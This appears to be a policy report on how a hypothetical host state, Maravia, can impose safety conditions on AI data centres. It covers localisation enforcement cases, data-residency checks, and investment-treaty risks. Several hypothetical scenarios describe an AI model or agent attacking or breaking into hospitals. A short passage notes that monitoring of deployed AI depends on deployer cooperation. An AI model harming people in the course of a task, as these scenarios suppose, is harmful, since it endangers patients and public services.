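| Local copy | Keep a copy in the country, though other copies may be abroad | Vietnam's Decree 53, once the authorities order a company to comply |
| Local storage only | Keep no copy abroad | India's rule on payment data |
| Local processing | Do the computing in the country as well | Hungary's rule for state and local government bodies |
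| Conditional transfer | Meet certain conditions before sending data abroad | Switzerland's rule that personal data may go only to countries with adequate protection |

India's payment data rule treats storage and processing differently. A card network may process an Indian payment abroad, but within a day it must bring the data back to India and delete the foreign copy.

Data localisation laws are spreading. *The Global Battle for Data Control* (Geist, 2026) lists more than 30 countries whose data or cloud rules appear in the US government's annual report on trade barriers. References to such rules rose by about half between the 2025 and 2026 reports. Some of the rules may breach trade treaties.

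### Russia: a blocked website and years of fines

Russia passed its localisation law in 2014 but first enforced it in 2016, against LinkedIn, which had more than 6 million registered users there, according to Fortune (2016). In August a Moscow court ordered the site blocked. LinkedIn's lawyer argued that the case was against its American company, while its Irish company handled the data of users outside the United States, according to TASS's *Russia upholds ban on LinkedIn* (2016). The appeal court rejected this argument on 10 November, and the block began a week later, according to Reuters' *Russia Starts Blocking LinkedIn Social Network* (2016). LinkedIn lost its Russian business but still did not comply, and in March 2017 the regulator, Roskomnadzor, said the company had refused to move its data.

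Other companies also kept Russian data abroad. Many observers thought Roskomnadzor had singled out LinkedIn to strengthen its position in negotiations, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Turns the Switch off on LinkedIn*.

Russia has mostly enforced its data localisation law with fines since then. In February 2020 a court fined Facebook and Twitter 4 million roubles each, about $54,000. Global Voices' *Russian court issues bigger fines to social media companies* (2021) reported that technology companies with Russian offices had localised their data, while Western social media companies had ignored the demands. In June 2022 a court fined Google 15 million roubles for a repeated breach, according to Reuters' *Russian court fines Google $260,000 for breaching data rules* (2022). The fine equalled 30 seconds of revenue for Google's parent company that year.

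Russian courts are still fining foreign companies for failing to store Russians' data locally. In August 2026 a court fined Google another 3.8 million roubles and Microsoft 3.5 million, according to РИА Новости's *Суд оштрафовал Google за отказ локализовать данные россиян* (2026). Roskomnadzor has also turned to video game companies, and Take-Two and Electronic Arts were each fined 2 million roubles in April. The investigative outlet Verstka found that Russian courts had received at least eight complaints against foreign game studios since December 2025, according to Meduza's *Russia’s media regulator fines Take-Two and Electronic Arts over data storage violations* (2026).

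Roskomnadzor's figures suggest much better compliance, but they are hard to trust. It said in 2016 that Google had taken the necessary steps, according to IBTimes UK's *Russia to block access to LinkedIn following court ruling on user data* (2016). In 2023 it named Microsoft among about 600 foreign companies that had localised their data, www1.ru (2023) reported. Courts later fined both companies for failing to localise data. The companies may have moved the data for some services and not others.

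Russia has also tried to bring foreign companies within reach of enforcement through a separate law that requires some of them to open a Russian branch, office or subsidiary, as Digital Policy Alert's *Tagansky District Court issued ruling against Google* explains. Since 2023, foreign hosting and cloud providers have also had to open local bank accounts and identify their clients, according to Geist. But companies ignore these rules too. РАПСИ's *Суд оштрафовал Google, TikTok и Pinterest за нарушение законодательства РФ* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a judge fined Zoom almost 66 million roubles and Google 10 million under the local-office law. The judge fined Google another 200,000 roubles for not paying an earlier penalty.

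Even a local subsidiary gives a host only limited leverage. In 2022 Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's local subsidiary, which could then not pay its staff and filed for bankruptcy, Tech Observer reported. A host can do this only once if the parent company is willing to let the subsidiary fail. Many Western companies also left Russia or suspended sales there after the invasion of Ukraine that year, so the recent fines are weak evidence of how companies behave in a market they still want.

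### India: no new customers

In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the country's central bank, gave payment companies six months to start storing all their Indian payment data "only in India". The companies also had to submit a report from an auditor on CERT-In's approved list. The RBI wanted "unfettered supervisory access" to the data, according to The Wire's *RBI lifts curbs on Mastercard over issuing new cards* (2022).

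Mastercard still did not comply, and in July 2021 the Reserve Bank of India (2021) barred it from adding new customers in India. The bar did not affect existing cardholders. After almost 11 months, the Reserve Bank of India (2022) lifted it because Mastercard had shown "satisfactory compliance". The Reserve Bank imposed similar bars on American Express and Diners Club in 2021 and later lifted them.

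The bar put pressure on Mastercard without disrupting anyone's payments, so the RBI could leave it in place for months. Mastercard regarded India as a key growth market, and its rivals could sign up customers while the bar lasted. The RBI also had a clear legal basis, because Mastercard needed its authorisation to run a card network. But the RBI waited more than two and a half years after its own deadline to act.

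### China: Apple hands over iCloud

Apple moved its Chinese customers' data without being publicly fined or blocked. A Chinese law that took effect in June 2017 required companies to keep personal information and other important data in the country. On 28 February 2018 Apple handed its iCloud service for mainland China to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a state-owned company. Caixin Global's *Apple Hands Off China iCloud Data Operations* (2018) reported that the two companies were also investing $1 billion in a data centre. Apple said it had argued against applying the rules to iCloud but was "ultimately unsuccessful", according to MacRumors (2018).

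Apple could hardly leave China. *Censorship, surveillance and profits*, a 2021 New York Times investigation carried by Business Standard, said that Apple earned a fifth of its revenue in the China region and assembled nearly all its products there. An adviser who had studied Apple's Chinese supply chain concluded that the company had no "Plan B". Few host states could put that kind of pressure on a company.

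### Indonesia and Vietnam: softer rules

In 2012, Indonesia required companies to store a wide range of data locally within five years. *Indonesia relaxes data storage rules to allow placement abroad* (Diela, 2019) reports that the government largely did not enforce the rule and that foreign technology companies complained it discouraged investment. In 2019, Semuel Pangerapan, the responsible director general, said the government "cannot oblige them to localize their data" (The Jakarta Post, *Government does about-face onshore data storage plan*, 2019).

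That October, a new regulation let private companies store data abroad if the Indonesian authorities could still supervise the companies and access the data. Government data had to stay in the country. The law firm ABNR thought the old requirement had been doomed from the start because the internet industry is so global (*Indonesia Issues Important New Regulation on Electronic (Network and Information) Systems*).

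The new regulation also required private companies to register with the government, and Indonesia did enforce that requirement. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Steam, Yahoo and several other services that had not registered. Some then registered and were back within days. The same threat of blocking worked better for registration than for localisation because registering costs a company much less than moving its servers.

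Vietnam's Decree 53, from 2022, requires affected companies to store data locally only after a violation and a written request from the cybersecurity police, according to Allen & Gledhill (2022). This spares law-abiding companies the expense, but the police may have to wait months for local data after something goes wrong.

### Thailand's new cloud rules

Thailand's cloud security standard took effect on 10 September 2026, according to newswit's *NT ย้ำมาตรฐาน Cloud Security ร่วมสร้างระบบนิเวศคลาวด์ที่เชื่อมั่นได้* (2026). The primary data centre for high-impact data must be in Thailand, but backups may also be elsewhere in Southeast Asia or in Hong Kong. Linklaters' *Enhanced data laws in Southeast Asia* notes that the standard defines "high-impact data" only vaguely.

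Thailand's cybersecurity standard for cloud services applies to organisations that use the services as well as to providers. An earlier draft would have made customers report to the cybersecurity agency within 30 days of implementing the standard, according to Mondaq's *Thailand issues draft cybersecurity standards for cloud services*. A foreign provider that ignores the standard may therefore lose Thai customers even if the agency never fines it. The standard is too new to have much of an enforcement record.

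### What made companies comply?

Sanctions worked best when they threatened revenue the company was unwilling to give up. Mastercard changed its systems to keep growing in India, and Apple complied to stay in China. LinkedIn refused to comply even after losing all its Russian users, so even a complete ban can fail if the company can do without the market.

The regulator also has to be able to detect violations. India made companies pay for an audit and send in the result. Russia did not find out that the Chinese shopping site Taobao was storing Russians' data in China until it investigated a leak from July 2025, according to Говорит Москва's *РКН оштрафовал китайский Taobao на 1 млн руб. за хранение данных россиян*. A court fined Taobao 1 million roubles almost a year after the leak.

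These are only a few cases, and the companies differed in other ways. Apple, for example, depended on Chinese factories as well as Chinese customers. Indonesia's experience also suggests that the cost of complying matters, which gives host countries a reason to start with duties that cost little to meet, such as registration and incident reports.

### What can data-residency controls show?

Data-residency controls are technical settings that keep data in a chosen place and records that show where it has been. Cloud providers already offer many of these controls.

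| Control | What it can show a regulator | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Region setting | Where the provider's software should store the data | Backups, error logs and copies that support staff have made |
| Network logs | How much data left the site, and where it went | What was in encrypted traffic |
| Key records | Where the encryption keys are and who has used them | What somebody did with the data after decrypting it |
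| Timing test | That a machine holding the data is nearby | Another copy abroad |

The timing test relies on the speed of light, which limits a signal in optical fibre to about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Suppose a Maravian inspector asks a server for a fingerprint of a random part of a file, mixed with a number she has just made up. If the correct answer arrives within one millisecond, the signal has gone there and back, so the server is at most 100 kilometres away.

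A test at the port could confirm that a local copy exists, but no test there can rule out a second copy in London. A regulator can therefore check a rule that requires a local copy much more easily than one that bans storage elsewhere. Similarly, Maravia could confirm that the Japanese tenant's model weights were at the port, but not that nobody had copied them elsewhere.

A local-processing rule is even harder to check when the service uses AI, because the provider can store a customer's files in Maravia and send each question to a model running in another country. The inspector would need the provider's routing records as well as its storage settings.

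The operator also runs the software that produces most of this evidence. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict AI models in use and found that 15 rely on technology already in commercial operation. But they work only if the company deploying the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a deployer with a state's resources.

### Access and security

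A host country may be unable to read data stored locally if the encryption keys are held abroad. Global Referral Group's *How are foreign investors need to prepare for Vietnam's data localization regulation* notes that Vietnam's decree does not make clear whether companies may store the data in encrypted form.

The Chinese negotiators cared about the encryption keys as well as the servers. Apple wanted to keep the iCloud keys in the United States, but they eventually went to China. The New York Times reported that this made it easier for the government to get customers' data, although the documents the newspaper saw did not show that the government had done so. Apple said it still controlled the keys. Under the current *iCloud operated by GCBD Terms and Conditions*, customers can also turn on stronger encryption for some data, which GCBD cannot help them recover if they lose their keys.

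China's access to data also depends on other laws. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Cory (2026) described China as having the world's most elaborate rules on data and the least constrained state access to it. A host with stronger legal safeguards would have to specify when officials may demand data, who must decrypt it and which court can review the demand.

Indonesia's 2019 regulation replaced the requirement to keep data in the country with a requirement to give the authorities access to it. Local cloud companies objected that Indonesian police might lack the authority to make a company hand over data stored abroad and would have to wait for another country's officers. The objection was reasonable, because police can search servers in the country and question the people who run them. But a foreign government may still be able to demand the same data from the operator's parent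 company.

Storing data locally does not necessarily make it safe. In June 2024 criminals encrypted data at one of Indonesia's temporary national data centres and demanded $8 million. The attack disrupted services at more than 200 public bodies, including immigration checks at airports. Officials admitted that most of the data at the site had no backup. A localisation rule can increase this risk if it leads many organisations to keep their data in the same few buildings.

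### Does the record apply to AI data centres?

Localisation laws are meant to make a company bring data or equipment into the country, while safety conditions apply to a company that has already built there or wants to. LinkedIn could refuse Russia's localisation demand and lose only its Russian users, but the companies at Maravia's port have an expensive building and thousands of chips that they cannot move quickly.

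On the other hand, a data centre that mainly serves foreigners earns little from the host's market. If the British provider rents out all 40,000 chips at the port for $3 per chip-hour, it takes in $2.88 million a day, or about $1.05 billion a year. If Maravian customers account for 2% of that, a ban on local sales would cost the provider about $21 million a year. Cutting off the site's electricity, including the backup supply, would cost it the same amount in about a week.

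Control over power and permits therefore gives Maravia more leverage than access to its market does. Power is also hard to replace. Near Tokyo, a new grid connection can take more than ten years (KWM, *Data Centres APAC Regulatory Guide*, 2025). Thailand's freeze on approvals put 166 data centre projects on hold in September 2026 (Udinmwen, *Thailand wants more from its data center boom*, 2026). The minimum requirements Thailand announced in October cover matters such as location, fuel storage and water (The Straits Times, *Thailand sets new rules for data centres as applications surge*, 2026). But a host could use the same control over approvals to require customer verification or a security standard.

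A provider's failure to check who really owns a customer may be harder to detect than a breach of a localisation law. The location of a company's data is a question of fact, but an inspector has to judge whether a provider looked hard enough for the real owners. Requiring a report from an approved auditor, as India does, would help if the auditor knew what a good check looked like.

Maravia could also copy India's sanction. If the British provider failed to verify its customers, the regulator could forbid it to accept new large tenants or install more chips until it fixed the problem. Hospitals and other existing customers would keep their service. The ban would hurt a growing site most. If the port were already full and its tenants had signed five-year contracts, the provider might lose almost nothing for years. Reducing the site's power allowance, as Singapore's new law allows, would then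 work better. A 10% cut would cost the provider about $288,000 a day.

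## Could a condition breach an investment or trade treaty?

A condition can breach a treaty, but a host country can avoid most of the risk by acting early and treating companies alike. A safety duty would be hard to challenge if it covered every data centre and operators knew about it before they spent money. A government risks a claim if it imposes an expensive duty on one foreign company whose data centre is already built, without giving clear reasons or letting the company respond.

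An *investment treaty* is an agreement between states that protects foreign investors and usually lets them take the host state to arbitration. Trade agreements mostly bind governments to each other, so an operator that thinks Maravia has broken one must persuade its home government to bring the case. Some modern agreements contain both kinds of rules, such as the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries that includes Britain.

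### How an investor brings a claim

Suppose Maravia has investment treaties with Singapore, Britain and Japan, and orders the British provider to stop renting out its chips. The provider must first show that it is a British investor with an investment in Maravia. This is usually easy, because most treaties define investment broadly, covering shares, machinery and contract rights. It then notifies the government of the dispute, and many treaties require a few months of negotiation before it can bring a claim.

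If the talks fail, the provider files a request for arbitration, often at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank Group. Each side normally chooses one arbitrator, and a third presides. The three decide whether they can hear the case, whether Maravia broke the treaty and, if so, how much it owes.

Tribunals normally award money and leave the rule in place, so Maravia could lose the case, pay and keep its condition. If it refused to pay, the provider could ask courts in other countries to seize Maravia's commercial property there. Both sides also face high legal costs, which *Empirical Study: Costs, Damages and Duration in Investor-State Arbitration* (Hodgson, Kryvoi and Hrcka, 2021) puts at an average of $6.4 million for investors and $4.7 million for states.

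A company further up the chain of ownership may also be able to claim. Deutsche Telekom held just under 20% of an Indian company, Devas, through a subsidiary in Singapore. A tribunal let it claim under Germany's treaty with India because nothing in the treaty required direct ownership, according to *India found in breach of BIT with Germany by UNCITRAL tribunal*, a case summary from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. One decision by Maravia could therefore lead to several claims under different treaties.

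This has limits. The tobacco company Philip Morris put its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, then sued under Hong Kong's investment treaty with Australia. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights.

### What the investor has to show

To claim discrimination, the British provider must show that Maravia treated it worse than a local or third-country company in similar circumstances. For a site with 40,000 AI chips, a local company renting out 20,000 chips would be a good comparison, but a Maravian web host with 50 servers would not.

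Most treaties also promise "fair and equitable treatment". The phrase is vague, but tribunals have found breaches where states acted arbitrarily, followed unfair procedures or broke promises that had persuaded a company to invest. The standard doesn't normally stop a state from changing its laws. In *Parkerings v. Lithuania* (2007), the tribunal saw nothing objectionable in a state changing its law unless it had agreed not to.

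Hosts get into more trouble when they take back a financial benefit. Romania offered tax breaks and other incentives to companies that invested in poor regions, then withdrew some of them early as it prepared to join the EU. A tribunal awarded the investors $116 million for unfair treatment, according to UNCTAD's *Sweden*, a list from the UN trade body's database of investment disputes. The list also records that Spain had to pay €30.9 million to two investors after energy reforms that included cuts to renewable energy subsidies. Those reforms applied to the whole sector, so a general law does not always protect the state. If Maravia wants to be able to withdraw a tax break from an operator that neglects security, it should make security a condition of the tax break from the start.

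Expropriation means taking an investment or destroying nearly all its value. A state may do this for a public purpose if it follows a fair procedure, does not discriminate and pays compensation. Ordinary regulation rarely amounts to expropriation. If customer verification cost the British provider $5 million a year, for example, that would be about 0.5% of the $1.05 billion it earns from the port.

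A security order can cost a company much more when it makes existing equipment useless. In 2023 Denmark ordered the network operator TDC NET to remove Huawei equipment from part of its fibre network. *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear* (Xu, 2026) reports that the court treated the order as an expropriation. TDC NET had built the network in good faith since 2011, the order in practice meant replacing all of it, and the order targeted only that company. The court awarded 80 million kroner of the 195 million TDC NET sought.

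The case arose under Denmark's constitution, so a host can owe compensation even to a company that no treaty protects. EU law may favour the state more. In March 2026 an advocate general, who advises the EU's highest court, considered Estonia's restrictions on Huawei equipment in the network of the mobile operator Elisa. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the advocate general thought that such a ban restricts how a company uses its property but does not take the property away, and that the company would get compensation only if the burden on it was disproportionately heavy. The opinion does not bind the court, which had apparently not ruled by early December. Courthouse News reported that Elisa welcomed the opinion's emphasis on checking proportionality and said security measures must rest on specific risks.

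#### Banned performance requirements

Some treaties also ban *performance requirements*, which make a company favour the local economy in how it does business. Common examples are requirements to buy local goods, export a fixed share of production or transfer technology to a local partner. The CPTPP also bars host countries from making foreign investors use local technology.

None of the four main conditions breaches a treaty by itself, but careless drafting could cause a breach. If inspectors want a monitoring device on the network, Maravia should specify what the device has to do and let companies choose the manufacturer. The CPTPP also bars rules that reserve senior management jobs for people of a particular nationality. Maravia can require someone in the country to be able to carry out a shutdown order, but it should not require that person to be Maravian.

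### Promises not to change the rules

In a contract's *stabilisation clause*, the state promises the investor that new laws won't make the project less profitable. Such clauses are common in mining and energy, where a company spends billions before it earns anything. Data centre developers have the same reason to ask for one.

A *freezing clause* exempts the project from new laws for a fixed period. If Maravia's port lease had a 15-year freezing clause, the Singaporean operator could refuse to install shutdown equipment that parliament required in the third year. An *economic equilibrium clause* lets the new law apply but makes the state cover the cost. If the equipment cost $10 million and exercises cost another $1 million a year for the remaining 12 years, Maravia would owe the operator $22 million.

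A broken promise of this kind can also lead to a treaty claim. Some treaties have an *umbrella clause*, which requires the state to keep its commitments to investors. Even without one, the operator could argue that it invested because of the promise and that breaking the promise was unfair.

Maravia's safest course is to refuse such clauses. If an operator won't build without one, Maravia can limit the clause to taxes and fees, and state in the contract that the operator must comply with new rules on safety, cybersecurity and national security at its own expense.

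Data centre contracts between companies increasingly specify how the parties will divide the cost of new regulation, according to A&O Shearman's *Geopolitics, AI, and data center development*. The Singaporean operator might therefore pass part of the $10 million on to the British provider. The contract would not bind Maravia, but it would affect which company had suffered a loss and could claim for it.

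### Who judges the security exception?

Many treaties have an *essential security exception*, which lets a state take measures it needs for its essential security even if they would otherwise breach the treaty. The wording of the exception determines how closely a tribunal can examine the state's decision.

| Treaty | Key wording | Who decides whether the measure qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| India and Mauritius | Action "directed to the protection of" essential security interests | The tribunal, but the state need not prove necessity |
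| India and Germany | Restrictions "to the extent necessary" for that protection | The tribunal, including how much was necessary |
| United States and Rwanda | Measures the state "considers necessary" | Mainly the state |
| GATT, the WTO's agreement on goods | Action the state "considers necessary", in listed circumstances | The state judges the need, and a panel checks the circumstances |

Lawyers call the American wording *self-judging*. A tribunal can probably still check that the state acted in good faith. A footnote in the trade agreement between the United States and Peru is meant to prevent even that check, by requiring the tribunal to find that the exception applies once a state has invoked it.

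#### Two awards on one cancelled contract

In 2005 Devas leased capacity on two Indian satellites, along with S-band radio spectrum, from the state-owned company Antrix. In February 2011 a cabinet committee cancelled the deal, saying India needed the spectrum for defence and paramilitary forces, railways, public utilities, "societal needs" and "strategic requirements". Devas' Mauritian investors and Deutsche Telekom brought separate claims, and both tribunals had to decide whether national security excused the cancellation.

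The Mauritian investors' case, *CC/Devas v. India*, came first. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award on Jurisdiction and Merits* describes military requests for S-band spectrum as early as 2004 and a "sudden frenzy" to cancel the contract in June 2010, after newspapers suggested improper dealings. The arbitrators thought fear of a political scandal was a likely explanation for the haste. But they gave most weight to the cabinet committee's final decision, because governments often have mixed motives.

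The majority accepted that reserving spectrum for defence and paramilitary forces protected essential security. It did not accept this for train tracking, distance learning or crop forecasting, which officials had listed among the other needs for the spectrum. India's phrase "strategic requirements" did not establish a security purpose either, because governments also have economic and health strategies.

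The arbitrators then had to divide the spectrum between the two purposes, although India had never allocated any of it to the armed forces. The military had asked for 17.5 megahertz by 2012, another 40 by 2017 and another 50 by 2022, a total of 107.5, which was more than the 70 that Devas had leased. But the majority pointed out that governments rarely grant military requests in full, and that India had not allocated even the first 17.5 megahertz by 2015. It decided that security needs could reasonably account for at most 60% of Devas' spectrum, so India had to pay compensation for the other 40%.

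The 60% figure was a rough judgement. One arbitrator, David Haigh, rejected the security defence; according to IISD's *PCA tribunal holds India liable for unlawful expropriation and FET breach* (2018), he thought India's only settled aim was to end the contract as cheaply as possible. The tribunal later awarded the investors $111 million plus interest.

In *Deutsche Telekom v. India* (2017), the exception failed completely. The exception in the German treaty covered restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for essential security. The tribunal agreed that military needs could qualify, but India had mixed them with societal needs in nearly every document and had not earmarked the spectrum for the military. India therefore could not show how much of the cancellation its security required. The tribunal also concluded from later events that the military could have met its needs without the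 cancellation.

They also found the procedure unfair, because officials had rushed to cancel the contract after press reports of corruption, without gathering evidence or giving Devas or Deutsche Telekom a chance to respond. India had to pay Deutsche Telekom $93 million plus interest. India challenged the liability award in Switzerland's highest court, which rejected the challenge by three votes to two.

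The difference in wording explains part of the contrast, but the tribunals also read the evidence differently. India had never defined the security share, which the majority in the Mauritian case was willing to estimate, while the arbitrators in the German case held India responsible for leaving it undefined. A host cannot know in advance how strict a tribunal will be, so it should assume the stricter approach.

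If Maravia has to close the port site because a foreign intelligence service is stealing model weights there, the minister's order should give that reason and describe the evidence. It should not add that the closure will save electricity or help local cloud companies. Either remark could persuade a tribunal that part of the closure had nothing to do with security.

#### Emergencies at the World Trade Organization

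After the 2014 crisis, Russia restricted goods crossing its territory from Ukraine to Central Asia. When Ukraine complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), Russia argued that it alone could judge its security measures. In *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019), the panel rejected that argument but still ruled for Russia.

The WTO exception that Russia invoked covers action in wartime or another "emergency in international relations". The panel held that it, rather than Russia, must decide whether such an emergency existed, and found that one did. A state can mostly define its own essential security interests, but it must do so in good faith, and the measure must have a plausible connection to them. The further the situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely the state has to explain the threat.

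In 2022, WTO panels rejected the same defence for American steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no such emergency. The United States appealed, but the WTO's appeal body has had too few members to hear cases since 2019, so the rulings are not binding.

The WTO's agreement on services, which would cover cloud computing, has nearly the same exception. Maravia could rely on it if a hostile state were attacking the port, but an AI agent that broke into hospitals by accident would hardly count as an emergency in international relations. Maravia would do better to use the agreement's general exceptions, which permit measures necessary to protect human life or public order.

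#### Huawei v. Sweden

Huawei's claim against Sweden, the case closest to a licence condition, is still undecided. In 2020 Sweden's telecoms regulator required bidders for 5G licences to keep Huawei's equipment out of their new networks and to remove it from existing ones by 2025. Huawei filed its claim in January 2022, alleging discrimination, unfair treatment and indirect expropriation. UNCTAD puts the amount claimed at 5.2 billion kronor, or $569 million.

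The tribunal held its hearing in London from 25 November to 5 December 2024, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 8* (2024), and final written arguments were due in May 2025. It does not appear to have issued an award by early December 2026, almost five years after Huawei filed. Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, who presided over the Deutsche Telekom case, also presides over this one.

Sweden's treaty with China dates from 1982 and appears to have no security exception. Sweden therefore has to argue that its condition was fair and proportionate. The European Commission applied to make a submission in the case. Sweden supported the application and Huawei opposed it, according to ICSID's *Procedural Order No. 6*.

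An award in Huawei's favour would worry any host that names a company in a licence condition, while a win for Sweden would reassure hosts, though less so if the award depended on the details of Sweden's evidence. Either way, arbitrators in later cases would not have to follow the award.

### Do trade agreements stop a host from regulating data centres?

The CPTPP, the North American agreement (USMCA) and the Asian agreement (RCEP) restrict localisation laws with nearly the same ban. A member may not require a company to use or locate computing facilities in its territory "as a condition for conducting business" there. The agreements differ in their exceptions and in what they add about *source code*, the human-readable instructions that make up a program.

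| | CPTPP | USMCA | RCEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exception to the ban on forced location | For a legitimate public policy objective, if the restriction is no greater than required | None specific to the ban, only the agreement's general and security exceptions | For whatever the member considers necessary for a legitimate policy objective or its essential security |
| Can another member bring a case? | Yes | Yes | No |
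| Demands for source code | Banned as a condition of importing, selling or using mass-market software, but not software for critical infrastructure | Banned for all software and the algorithms in it, but regulators may demand code for a specific investigation or inspection | No ban |

The ban on forced location applies to a rule such as "you may sell cloud services to Maravians only if your servers are in Maravia", but not to one such as "if your servers are in Maravia, you must verify large customers". The British company can avoid the second rule by building elsewhere and still sell to Maravians. The CPTPP also expressly recognises that members may have their own rules on the use of computing facilities, including rules on security.

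A host can still breach the ban by accident. Suppose Maravia lets its hospitals buy AI services only from data centres that its own inspectors have visited, and the inspectors never travel abroad. A provider would then have to build in Maravia to sell to the hospitals. Maravia would solve the problem by accepting reports from approved foreign auditors.

Record-keeping rules have the same weakness. If Maravia required the British provider to store its customer records on a server at the port, Britain could complain that this was forced location. Requiring the provider instead to produce the records within 24 hours, wherever they are stored, would give inspectors nearly the same access.

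#### Source code

An inspector checking for a cyberattack tool may need to read a tenant's code. The CPTPP's ban on governments demanding source code covers only mass-market software, so it would probably not stop an inspector from reading a developer's private training code. The USMCA's ban covers private code too, but it lets a regulator demand code for a specific inspection if the regulator protects the code from disclosure. A rule requiring every tenant to deposit its code with the government before renting chips would be much harder to defend.

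Neither agreement makes clear whether model weights count as source code. They probably don't, because no programmer writes them. Under the USMCA, a developer would have a somewhat stronger argument that weights are covered, because that agreement refers to algorithms.

Governments disagree about how far these bans should go. In October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for rules on source code and data location in WTO talks, because it wanted room to regulate technology companies. Two years later it was again asking for such commitments.

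#### The American deals of 2025 and 2026

In a trade agreement signed with the United States on 26 October 2025, Malaysia promised not to discriminate against American digital services or make American companies hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business. Cambodia signed a similar agreement the same day. In July 2025, Indonesia had promised to give companies certainty about moving personal data to the United States.

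These deals give companies no right to arbitration, but the American government can enforce them by raising tariffs. This is faster than arbitration, and a small exporting country may fear it more. The deals' status became uncertain in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind them.

Malaysia's proposal to make data centre companies disclose their operators, locations and numbers of AI chips looks compatible with its treaty commitments. Disclosing the number of chips does not transfer any technology, and the requirement would not discriminate against foreign companies if it also applied to Malaysian ones.

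### Testing the four conditions

Suppose Maravia has treaties with all the protections described above. The table compares a law covering all large data centres, passed before the companies invested, with an order issued only to the British provider three years after the port site opened.

| Condition | General law before construction | Order to one foreign operator after construction |
|---|---|---|
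| Customer verification | Safe | Invites a claim if local rivals escape the duty |
| Incident reporting | Safe | Low risk, because the duty costs little |
| Inspection | Safe if the law protects secrets and limits demands for code | Invites a claim if visits are excessive or secrets leak |
| Shutdown | The power is safe, but a particular order can still be unfair | Highest risk, especially if the closure is permanent |

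"Before construction" has to mean before the company spends large sums. India argued that Devas had no protected investment because it still lacked an essential spectrum licence, but both tribunals rejected this. If the British provider has already bought land and ordered transformers, Maravia cannot assume it can refuse the last permit without consequences. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall brought a claim in 2009 over permits for a German coal plant that was already under construction. Germany settled, and the city of Hamburg relaxed its conditions on the plant's use of river water.

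**Customer verification.** Under the general law, the British provider could complain only about the cost of checking customers, which its rivals would bear too. Under the order to one company, it might also lose business. If a tenant with 2,000 chips moved to a Maravian competitor that doesn't check its customers, the provider would lose about $53 million a year at $3 per chip-hour. This is only 5% of its revenue from the port, far too little for expropriation, but it would be strong evidence of discrimination. Maravia could defend the order if the provider had already rented chips to a front company and the competitor had not.

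**Incident reporting.** An operator that already keeps security logs can write incident reports cheaply, so it would have little reason to spend $6.4 million on a claim. The legal risk comes from how the government uses the reports. If officials passed details of one company's security weaknesses to a local rival, that company could show both unfair treatment and a real loss.

**Inspection.** An operator would find it hard to call inspections arbitrary if a general law authorised random visits and a deeper examination when something remained unexplained. But if inspectors visited the British provider every week, never visited a similar local site and could not explain why, the visits would look like harassment. Maravia's best evidence would be a record of the unexplained meter reading or missing chips that led to each visit.

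**Shutdown.** A three-day order that closed the whole site would cost the British provider about $8.6 million in lost rent. A tribunal would be unlikely to call that expropriation, and Maravia could defend the order if it had good evidence and the law let the provider challenge the order quickly in court. Applying the order to only one company would not be discriminatory if the dangerous model was running only at that company's site.

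A permanent closure is different because it destroys most of the investment. If the provider had refused to stop a model that was attacking hospitals, Maravia could treat the closure as a penalty for breaking the law. But the Singaporean company that runs the building may have done nothing wrong, and it would have the strongest claim to compensation. Maravia should therefore remove the tenant or replace the provider if it can, and otherwise budget for compensation.

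Many cases will fall between the two columns, because a host passes a general law when some data centres are already running. Such a law is usually defensible if the state never promised not to change the rules. Giving operators time to adapt strengthens the state's defence, and Singapore gives existing operators six months to apply for a licence. But a sudden and very costly change can still lead to a large payment. Germany's law to phase out nuclear power applied to every operator, and Vattenfall claimed €4.7 billion. The case settled for €1.4 billion in 2021, after Germany's constitutional court had ruled that the companies were owed some compensation.

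If Maravia needs to act against a single operator, officials should write down the specific risk, tell the company and consider its reply before deciding, which India failed to do. In an emergency they may have to act first, but they can still hear the company within days. They should also choose a measure no broader than the risk requires, which will reduce the damages if Maravia loses a treaty claim.

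### Does the threat of claims deter regulation?

Some scholars fear *regulatory chill*, in which a government drops or weakens a good rule because an investor might sue. The usual example is cigarette packaging in New Zealand. In 2013 its government said it would wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's packaging law before bringing its own into force. New Zealand passed its law in 2016, after Australia had won against Philip Morris. Although the company's claim failed, it probably contributed to the delay of several years.

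Research on how common this is has produced mixed results. Van Harten and Scott (2016), in *Investment Treaties and the Internal Vetting of Regulatory Proposals*, interviewed officials in Ontario and found that ministries had changed how they vetted new rules to take account of trade and investment claims. Côté (2014), in *A Chilling Effect?*, looked more widely at health, safety and environmental regulation and found no observable evidence that investment treaties had reduced it. These findings can both be right, because officials may check proposals more carefully and still go ahead with most of them, and a study of published rules will miss proposals that a ministry abandoned in private.

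Little of this research concerns AI. McLaughlin (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in International Investment Law*, called the relationship between AI and investment treaties uncharted territory. No investor appears to have publicly brought a treaty claim against an AI safety rule, although the companies involved could easily afford to.

The threat may be more effective against a small host. A $4.7 million legal bill is trivial for Germany but could exceed the annual budget of Maravia's data centre regulator, and a ministry with two treaty lawyers may prefer to settle a weak claim. Maravia can reduce this pressure by having its treaty lawyers review the licensing law before the first operator arrives, when changing a clause costs almost nothing.

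## What happens when another government has a claim on the same data centre?

The host's conditions still apply, but the operator may be unable to obey them without breaking another country's law. It will then usually obey whichever government can do it more harm. For an AI data centre, that is often the United States, which can stop the supply of chips. A small host will lose many of these disputes, so it should look for conflicts before it grants a licence and settle them with the other governments.

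### American conditions on chips abroad

American export controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. They cover its resale and can cover its transfer between companies inside the host country. They also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, as Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains. The British provider at Maravia's port therefore has duties under American law, although neither the company nor the building is American.

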